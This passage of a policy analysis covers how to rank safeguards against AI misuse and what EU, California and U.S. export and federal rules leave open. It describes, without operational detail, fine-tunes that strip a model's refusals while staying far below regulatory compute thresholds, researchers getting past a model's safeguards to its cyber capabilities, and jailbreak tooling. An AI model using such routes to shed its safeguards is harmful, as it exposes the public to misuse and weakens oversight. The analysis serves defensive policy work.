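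Uncertainty about the number of attempts can also change the ranking. If costs are left out, the reseller improvement ranks above the fine-tuning one once there are 53 reseller attempts a year instead of 40. The developer is unlikely to know the number that precisely, because relays hide individual users. Investigating a sample of relay accounts may be more useful than refining the other estimates, since the result could change what the developer does.

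### Expected harm and worst cases

Real attacks differ enormously in how much harm they do, though the example treats all successful attacks as equally harmful. Suppose one pathway leads to two frauds a year that cost $1 million each, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion disaster. The expected loss is $2 million a year from the frauds and $1 million a year from the disaster. A developer that can afford to halve only one of these risks would choose the frauds if it ranked them by expected harm, but the disaster if it ranked them by worst case.

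Expected harm provides a common measure for different kinds of risk and accounts for how likely each one is. But people are bad at estimating very small probabilities, and a wrong estimate can change the ranking. If the chance of the disaster is really 1 in 200, its expected loss is $5 million a year and it should come first. Because expected harm is an average, it also treats a permanent loss the same as one that victims can recover from.

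Ranking by worst case protects against these errors, but someone can nearly always imagine a worse disaster. A developer that used only this method might spend its whole budget on preventing an attack that nobody could carry out, while ignoring frauds that happen every week.

A developer can combine the methods by first setting a limit on the chance of a disaster, then using expected harm to rank everything else. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year, the developer would have to cut the disaster risk tenfold before spending money on the frauds.

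Companies' safety frameworks partly work this way. In the typical process the Frontier Model Forum describes, developers first test whether a model has crossed a threshold for severe harm. If it has, they add safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they continue. Google's framework, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute (2025), includes a pre-deployment review of the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Google may update the case and its safeguards if later monitoring warrants it. It aims to keep residual risk "at acceptable levels", a phrase that doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

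### When several layers fail together

If two layers of safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. A third such layer reduces this to 0.1%.

Suppose instead that 5% of attackers have a method that defeats every layer. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so testing the layers one at a time gives the same results as before. However, about 5.3% of attacks get past two layers, and a third layer reduces this only to about 5.0%. A developer that assumed the layers fail independently would think the third layer had cut successful attacks by a factor of ten.

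Safeguards are more likely to fail together if they depend on the same thing. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may miss the same kinds of request. Someone who steals a verified user's credentials can both pass the identity check and use a model with fewer restrictions. A single setting can switch off protection for a whole group of users, as in Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats.

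GovAI's levels help identify some of these shared weaknesses, because fine-tuning can weaken both model-level safeguards, and downloading the model removes both deployment-level ones. A developer that wants a backup for one safeguard should therefore look at another level or outside the AI company.

The Frontier Model Forum does not recommend any single form of testing. Testing safeguards separately makes it easier to find and fix individual faults, while testing them together can reveal problems that appear only when they interact. The developer in the coverage table would need to run both kinds of test on every route, because two safeguards that fail independently for direct customers may fail together after fine-tuning.

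Failures can also combine across organisations. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* considers how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to an attack. If a distributor relies on the developer's checks and a government relies on both, one mistake by the developer can undermine three safeguards that seemed separate.

### What safeguards against biological misuse may be worth

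Biological attacks are too rare for analysts to compare years with and without a safeguard, so researchers have asked people to forecast a safeguard's effect. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* collected predictions from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters, often called superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models gained certain abilities or society adopted certain safeguards.

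According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if models had several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, an overview, reports that the experts' forecasts fell back close to the baseline with safeguards such as mandatory screening of DNA orders and protections on AI models.

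On these figures, the new abilities add 1.2 percentage points of risk a year. If that added risk persisted, it would mean about one extra epidemic every 83 years, or an average of at least 1,200 deaths a year. Safeguards that removed most of this risk would be very valuable, even if expensive.

But these forecasts are opinions about hypothetical conditions, and a safeguard may work less well when a company has to run it than people imagine. To use the forecasts in a coverage table, analysts would also need to estimate how much of the benefit comes from each measure, since an AI developer can strengthen its own model but can't screen DNA orders.

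The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* later compared forecasts of the eight-week laboratory trial with novices to its actual result. Active Site, which ran the trial, told the institute about it in August 2025. Superforecasters predicted the outcome more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028.

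Their forecasts also moved much closer together after they saw the results and one another's predictions. The evidence may have settled some disagreements, but people can also converge on a wrong answer. Even people who forecast a laboratory trial accurately may misjudge epidemics, which also depend on attackers' aims and how governments respond.

The forecasters expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the risk of an outbreak would only double. The ranking formula can give the same result if the uplift applies to only part of the risk. If novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk and became five times as likely to succeed, while everything else stayed the same, the total would double (0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2). This is one possible explanation for the forecast.

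### RAND's nine measures

In August 2026, RAND published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a study led by the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that the study's nine measures have four aims: managing access to dangerous information, making materials harder to get, detecting signs of misuse early, and deterring people from trying.

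These aims affect different parts of the formula. Deterrence reduces the number of attempts. Restricting materials and information lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and earlier detection lets authorities block more attempts. RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, since attackers have less reason to release a disease that doctors can quickly contain. Preparedness also reduces the harm if someone attacks anyway.

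Measures outside AI can be valuable even if they are moderately effective. In the invented case with three routes, the total residual risk is 4.2 successful attacks a year. Suppose tighter control of materials reduced the chance of success by a fifth on every route. This would prevent 0.84 attacks a year, more than any one of the developer's three improvements would prevent after accounting for attackers who switch to its other routes. Attackers would gain nothing by switching models, though some might find another source of materials.

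Guerra told Axios that she worries more about openly available biological tools and data than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access. Closing off the open resources could slow research, so she proposes tiered access to the data most vulnerable to misuse, as do Bloomfield and colleagues. She also proposes large projects to produce data for curing diseases.

*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026), a paper in RAND's collection, also favours layers of protection. Its proposals include filters on the inputs and outputs of biological design tools, better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment, and checks of audit logs before a company makes DNA. It considers feasibility as well as impact.

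### How far to trust the numbers

Critics can fairly object that a formula like this makes guesses look precise. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found little systematic data on how common or severe the harms were for the vast majority of AI risks. The report also found that nobody could be sure whether current safeguards would still work on more capable models.

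Errors in the four inputs multiply, as they do in Murray and colleagues' loss estimates, so a developer should treat the two improvements with net savings of 0.4 and 0.525 as roughly tied.

Some errors matter less for ranking improvements than for estimating total harm. If an analyst overestimates the harm of every attack by a factor of ten, the order of the improvements stays the same. An error that affects only one route, such as an undercount of reseller attempts, can change the order. Analysts can therefore give a range for each input and state which changes would reverse the ranking. If the same improvement ranks near the top under most reasonable assumptions, a developer has a good case for starting with it.

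Falsifiable predictions are also useful. The Belfer Center ends its pre-mortem with nine about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen. A developer could predict that blocking relay accounts will increase suspicious fine-tuning jobs, then check whether it does. Over time, such checks would replace some guesswork about displacement with evidence.

A list of gaps can be useful without any estimates. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in the oversight of AI safety, including regulators' lack of legal power to access models. Readers can see without a probability estimate that this gap keeps regulators from inspecting models.

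Even without figures for attempts or harm, the developer's coverage table shows that nobody is responsible for refusals after fine-tuning and that nobody has tested the classifiers on tuned models. The developer can appoint someone and order the test straight away. It should do both before stepping up enforcement against relays, because some of the people it blocks there may turn to fine-tuning.

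## What regulators cover and leave open

A developer can close some gaps by assigning them to one of its teams. When a gap lies between companies, as with a reseller that doesn't identify its buyers, lawmakers may have to decide who is responsible. AI laws place most of their duties on developers, even though some other businesses in the supply chain know more about who is using a model.

| Party | Duties under AI and export laws | Main gap |
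|---|---|---|
| Developer | In the EU, assess and reduce systemic risks. In California, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Smaller developers, and harms too small to count as catastrophic |
| Host | Under U.S. export rules, get a licence before supplying a lot of computing power to companies from certain countries | No general duty to look for misuse of the models it runs |
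| Modifier | In the EU, take on a developer's duties if the change is significant | Cheap changes that remove safeguards |
| Reseller | In the EU, possibly take on a developer's duties if the original developer has excluded the EU | No general duty to identify buyers or warn the developer |
| User | Obey the ordinary laws on fraud, hacking and weapons | Police usually act after the harm, and may have no power over users abroad |

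### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations a computer performs. The Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

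A company that signs must identify systemic risks in four steps:

- List the risks that could come from the model, using research, past incidents and what it knows about similar models.
- Work out which of these risks are systemic.
- Include four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people.
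- Write scenarios that describe how each systemic risk could lead to harm.

The company then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also keep monitoring the model after release. Its safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, given how it distributes the model.

The scenarios make the Code similar to the threat modelling that developers do voluntarily, and the first step requires them to look beyond the four named risks. Companies' own frameworks were weakest at this in SaferAI's 2025 assessment. But the company still writes the list, so a pathway that its staff never imagine will be missing here too. Bank fraud isn't one of the four named risks, so a company would have to analyse it only if it concluded that its model could cause fraud on a scale that affected society as a whole.

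### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new model and take on a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, this happens only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

The Commission generally presumes a significant change if a modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The unofficial *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives these two figures as though they applied to every modifier,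 which would make the threshold too low for many of the largest models.

A cheap fine-tune that removes a model's refusals falls far below the threshold. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and took 10²⁵ FLOPs to train. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If an attacker uses 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, the calculation is:

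6 × 100 billion parameters × 3 million tokens = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs

The threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, nearly two million times as much. The attacker would have to train the model on more than five trillion tokens to reach it. The amount of computing used is a reasonable guide to how much a modifier has added to a model's abilities, but it poorly reflects how much protection they have removed.

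The guidelines could still cover this attack, because a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests may pose a greater systemic risk. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes the threshold as only an "indicative criterion", and the Commission judges each case separately. Regulators seem unlikely to use this power often, because the Commission expects few current modifications to meet the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

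Even a modifier who became a provider would have duties only for the modification. This limit makes sense for an honest business, which can't test everything about someone else's model. A criminal would ignore the duties. The law could have more effect on a fine-tuning service, which regulators can find and which has customers to lose, but the guidelines would have to make clear whether the service or its customer counts as the modifier.

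A company can also become a provider without changing a model. If the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, a business that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes on the provider's duties. This could apply to some resellers, but regulators can enforce it only against those they can find.

### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, ten times the EU's figure. The strictest duties are for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these large developers must:

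- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year
- publish a summary of their safety assessments before they release a new or substantially modified model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months.

All covered developers, large or small, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company that only just qualifies as large, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue.

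New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that it copies much of the text of California's SB 53. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes that late amendments brought the two laws closer together but left some differences, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for developers to report an incident. Illinois has joined them with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together because all of them rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

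SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a lot of misuse. It covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also occur in one of a few ways, such as through expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The fraud group's thousands of small thefts wouldn't qualify. A very destructive cyberattack might not qualify either if people approved each main stage, as the operators did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

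SB 53 also lets developers choose how to assess risk. A framework could comply without mentioning resellers or fine-tuning, provided the company published it and followed it. The law counts a developer's fine-tuning of an earlier model toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it is unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must also count the compute used to train the original.

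*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, explains why California chose this approach in SB 53. AI changes so fast that detailed rules may be wrong by the time they take effect, but waiting to regulate could leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence for it, and gives the state ways to check their claims. One aim is to collect evidence for later laws.

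Whether this finds missing pathways will depend on choices California still has to make. The study names three: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. If the state accepts a few general paragraphs, companies can keep listing only familiar threats, but outsiders can look for gaps if it requests the scenarios and access routes the companies examined. The study also says California needs more capacity to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors to the study have since taken jobs with interested parties, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the office that receives the incident reports.

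Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical, finding that SB 53 aligns only partially or vaguely with ten principles, including safety and accountability. It also questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because it holds developers to their own commitments. Both views can be right, because disclosure makes an unaddressed misuse pathway easier to notice, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to address it.

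California may soon go further. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state set minimum safety standards itself, require independent testing during training and deployment, and gain the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). He had already signed laws that set standards for independent evaluators and create a public register of them. A California legislator points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators have a conflict of interest because the companies they assess pay them. An evaluator that depends on a developer for work may hesitate to report more misuse pathways.

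### When access to a model became an export

U.S. export law normally covers things that leave the country or pass to a foreigner, such as chips, software and technical information. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied it to the use of a model on its developer's own servers. The department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its foreign employees in the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without a published rule.

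According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly followed a warning from a U.S. company that researchers had found a way past the safeguards to the models' full cyber capabilities. HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, says the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic objected that it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, and switched the models off for everyone. It chose to negotiate instead of going to court. On 26 June, the department let it restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of trusted organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

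Mayer Brown raises doubts about three parts of the department's legal case:

- **The model as technology.** Export law covers technology that is needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter didn't say which item the models were needed for.
- **Access as an export.** In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely isn't an export if the user doesn't receive the software or its source code.
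- **A worldwide ban.** One of the rules that the letter cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia. The department used it to cover every foreign person in the world.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that the department doesn't have this power yet. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that officials already claim. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access to Fable 5, sued to overturn the directive. The directive was lifted, which ended the immediate problem but didn't settle whether the department could issue another like it.

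The directive quickly cut off attackers' direct access to the models, but it also cut off defenders who were using them to find and fix flaws. A ban only on foreigners would have been less disruptive, but it would have done nothing about criminals in the United States, and a developer can't tell the nationality of someone who uses a relay.

The directive's legal theory could matter more for resale than for direct access. If access is an export, a reseller that passes it on to a foreign customer may also be exporting and could need its own licence. That would give the government a way to act against unauthorised resellers. An ordinary cloud company could also need a licence to let a foreign customer use an AI product, which is why Mayer Brown warns that the precedent could spread well beyond Anthropic.

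### Rules on weights and rented chips

The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export many chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026.

| | AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Anthropic directive (June 2026) | Remote access rule (November 2026) |
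|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Chips, and weights of advanced closed models | Foreigners' access to two hosted models | Chips in data centres that rent computing power to certain companies |
| Who must comply | Any exporter | Anthropic | Chip suppliers and data centres |
| Status in December 2026 | Rescinded, never enforced | Lifted after 18 days | In force since 19 November |

A developer can cut off access to a model but can't recall weights it has released, so access and weights call for different controls. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that the government should treat the two separately and tell allies when it might withdraw access. Of the two earlier measures, the Diffusion Rule was better targeted in this respect, but it didn't apply to weights a developer had already published, so it wouldn't have covered open-weight models.

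The new rule deals with Chinese companies that can't buy advanced American chips but can rent time on them in other countries. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country. That is roughly the power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also covers customers who train or provide models on such a company's behalf, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a middleman.

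Lawyers have questioned this rule as well. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity. The bureau now claims that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

### Brokering and technical assistance

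Export law on physical goods already covers people who help with a deal without owning or shipping the goods. EU Regulation 2021/821, which controls items with both civilian and military uses, has separate rules for two kinds of helper.

A broker arranges a sale between two countries outside the EU, or buys goods in one such country to send to another. A broker in the EU needs permission if the item is on the EU's control list and the authorities have said it may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. A broker who already knows the item is meant for such a use has to report it. Companies that only provide transport, insurance, finance or general advertising don't count as brokers.

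Technical assistance means almost any technical service connected with a listed item, including repairs, testing, training and advice, in person or online. The conditions are similar to those for brokers. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt.

The regulation probably wouldn't apply to someone in the EU who brokers access to an American model for a military laboratory in a third country, because the EU's list doesn't appear to include general-purpose AI models and the laboratory would receive answers from the model without receiving the model itself. Even if the model later helped the laboratory with a pathogen on the list, the broker wouldn't have arranged a sale of the pathogen.

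Technical assistance fits fine-tuning better. A company that trains a model on a customer's laboratory data is providing a technical service, even if it never transfers the weights. If the customer wants the model to help develop a listed pathogen or piece of equipment, the service could count as assistance with that item even though the model isn't listed. But the authorities must have warned the company, or the company must know what the customer intends, and it may see only harmless-looking examples. The exception for public information could also protect someone who publishes an open-weight model or instructions for tuning it.

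American rules similarly forbid U.S. persons from knowingly supporting the development of weapons of mass destruction abroad, even if no controlled item changes hands. This could apply to a fine-tuning service or a reseller, but only if it knew what the customer was doing.

A rule that applies only when a company knows about a prohibited use gives companies a reason not to ask questions. The November rule on rented chips partly solves this by presuming that the supplier knows about a prohibited use if a data centre won't say who its customers are. Lawmakers could apply the same presumption when a reseller buys bulk access to a highly capable model and refuses to identify its buyers. They would need to limit it to the most dangerous capabilities so that small software companies that build on a model don't need export lawyers.

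The November rule seems to come closer than any other current rule to treating AI intermediaries as brokers. It wouldn't catch most relays, because they forward requests to the developer's servers and need few advanced chips of their own. The Remote Access Security Act and the updated AI OVERWATCH Act are also mainly about hardware. The latter would stop Chinese customers from ever buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None of these measures clearly covers a broker who only supplies accounts, identity documents or payment cards.

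### Should downstream developers have their own duties?

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, examined whether governments should regulate the businesses and individuals who modify other developers' models. They count both fine-tuning a model and building software around it to improve its performance as modification. They compared three options.

| Option | Main argument for it | Main argument against it |
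|---|---|---|
| Regulate the modifier | The modifier creates the new risk and knows what it changed | There are too many modifiers to supervise, and small ones may lack information about the original model |
| Regulate the original developer | There are few of them, with money and expertise | They can't foresee every change, and may forbid harmless ones to protect themselves |
| Issue guidance and clarify who is liable for harm | Places the smallest burden on innovation | May not reduce the risk enough |

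Williams and colleagues recommend that governments publish voluntary guidance and require original developers to reduce the risks from modification. They recommend narrow duties for modifiers only if modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

This order makes sense for hosted models, where the developer can restrict what customers change. It works less well for open-weight models, where a duty to prevent harmful modifications has to apply before release. A strict version of that duty would effectively ban the publication of some models, and all their benefits would be lost. A mild version might require only a worst-case evaluation like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

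Duties on those who modify models would mainly burden the people who pose the least danger, because a hospital adapting a model would comply and a fraud group wouldn't. The hospital might still weaken the model's refusals by accident, and a simple duty to retest them after tuning would help with that.

Regulators could also regulate fine-tuning services. Suppose 10,000 customers modify models through 20 services, and a regulator can carry out 40 inspections a year. It could inspect each service twice, or 0.4% of the customers once. A service also has the training data and can switch off the tuned model, so it is better able than most customers to meet a testing duty. Rejected customers could still use open-weight models, so regulating services would reduce misuse most where hosted models are much more capable than open-weight ones.

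Civil liability could partly fill the gap between these options. If victims could sue services that ignored obvious warnings, services would have a reason to check their customers even without a detailed rule. But victims would have to find out which model the criminals used and who altered it, and relays and downloads make that very hard.

### Federal proposals in December 2026

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to look for misuse pathways. Executive Order 14409, signed by President Donald Trump on 2 June, lets developers give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days of security review before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but HSF Kramer questions how voluntary it can feel given the directive against Anthropic ten days after the order. The administration finished the detailed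 framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders couldn't tell which kinds of misuse the reviews would cover.

The White House also has a voluntary accord with six companies, signed on 29 September. On 3 December they set deadlines of 31 December for the companies to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors, and 31 January 2027 to have minimum standards for internal controls, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord doesn't bind resellers or the many developers that haven't signed.

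| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports; let the Commerce Department suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | In the House; one of its two lead sponsors is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft | Require audits and incident reports; let the department block a model only through a federal court | Not introduced; Anthropic says it will revise the draft |
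| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in both houses |
| SAFE AI Act | Set up model testing led by NIST; prohibit software meant to bypass safety controls | Part of a policy framework from July |

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would apply only to the largest developers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Large-scale fraud wouldn't qualify, even if victims lost more than $1 billion.

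Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but it wouldn't have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53 without letting the Commerce Department set its own standards, so only Congress could add a rule about a new kind of misuse.

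Involving a court has some merit. In June, the department cut off two widely used models on 90 minutes' notice and on doubtful legal grounds, and a judge might have asked whether a narrower order would be enough. But a court could review an emergency order soon after it took effect, which would protect companies without delaying action against a real threat. Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on company security better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

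Anthropic promised changes after the criticism, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that differs from the draft in important ways. Federal law would set minimum requirements and states could set stricter ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm under existing law. Amodei also wants stronger measures against distillation, which could affect relays. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that supporters of a ban on superintelligence consider the outline inadequate.

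The FRONTIER Act has moved in a similar direction. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the Act itself, but the Act's Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can veto what they pass.

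Most of these proposals concentrate on what developers build and release. The SAFE AI Act, from Senator Mark Warner, is unusual because it also targets people further down the supply chain, by banning software for bypassing safety controls. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists it among the main proposals on model safety. Lawmakers would have to draft the ban carefully, because ordinary fine-tuning software can remove a model's refusals, and researchers such as FAR.AI's use jailbreak tools to find weaknesses that developers then fix. A ban based on the software's purpose could spare both, but prosecutors would have to prove that purpose.
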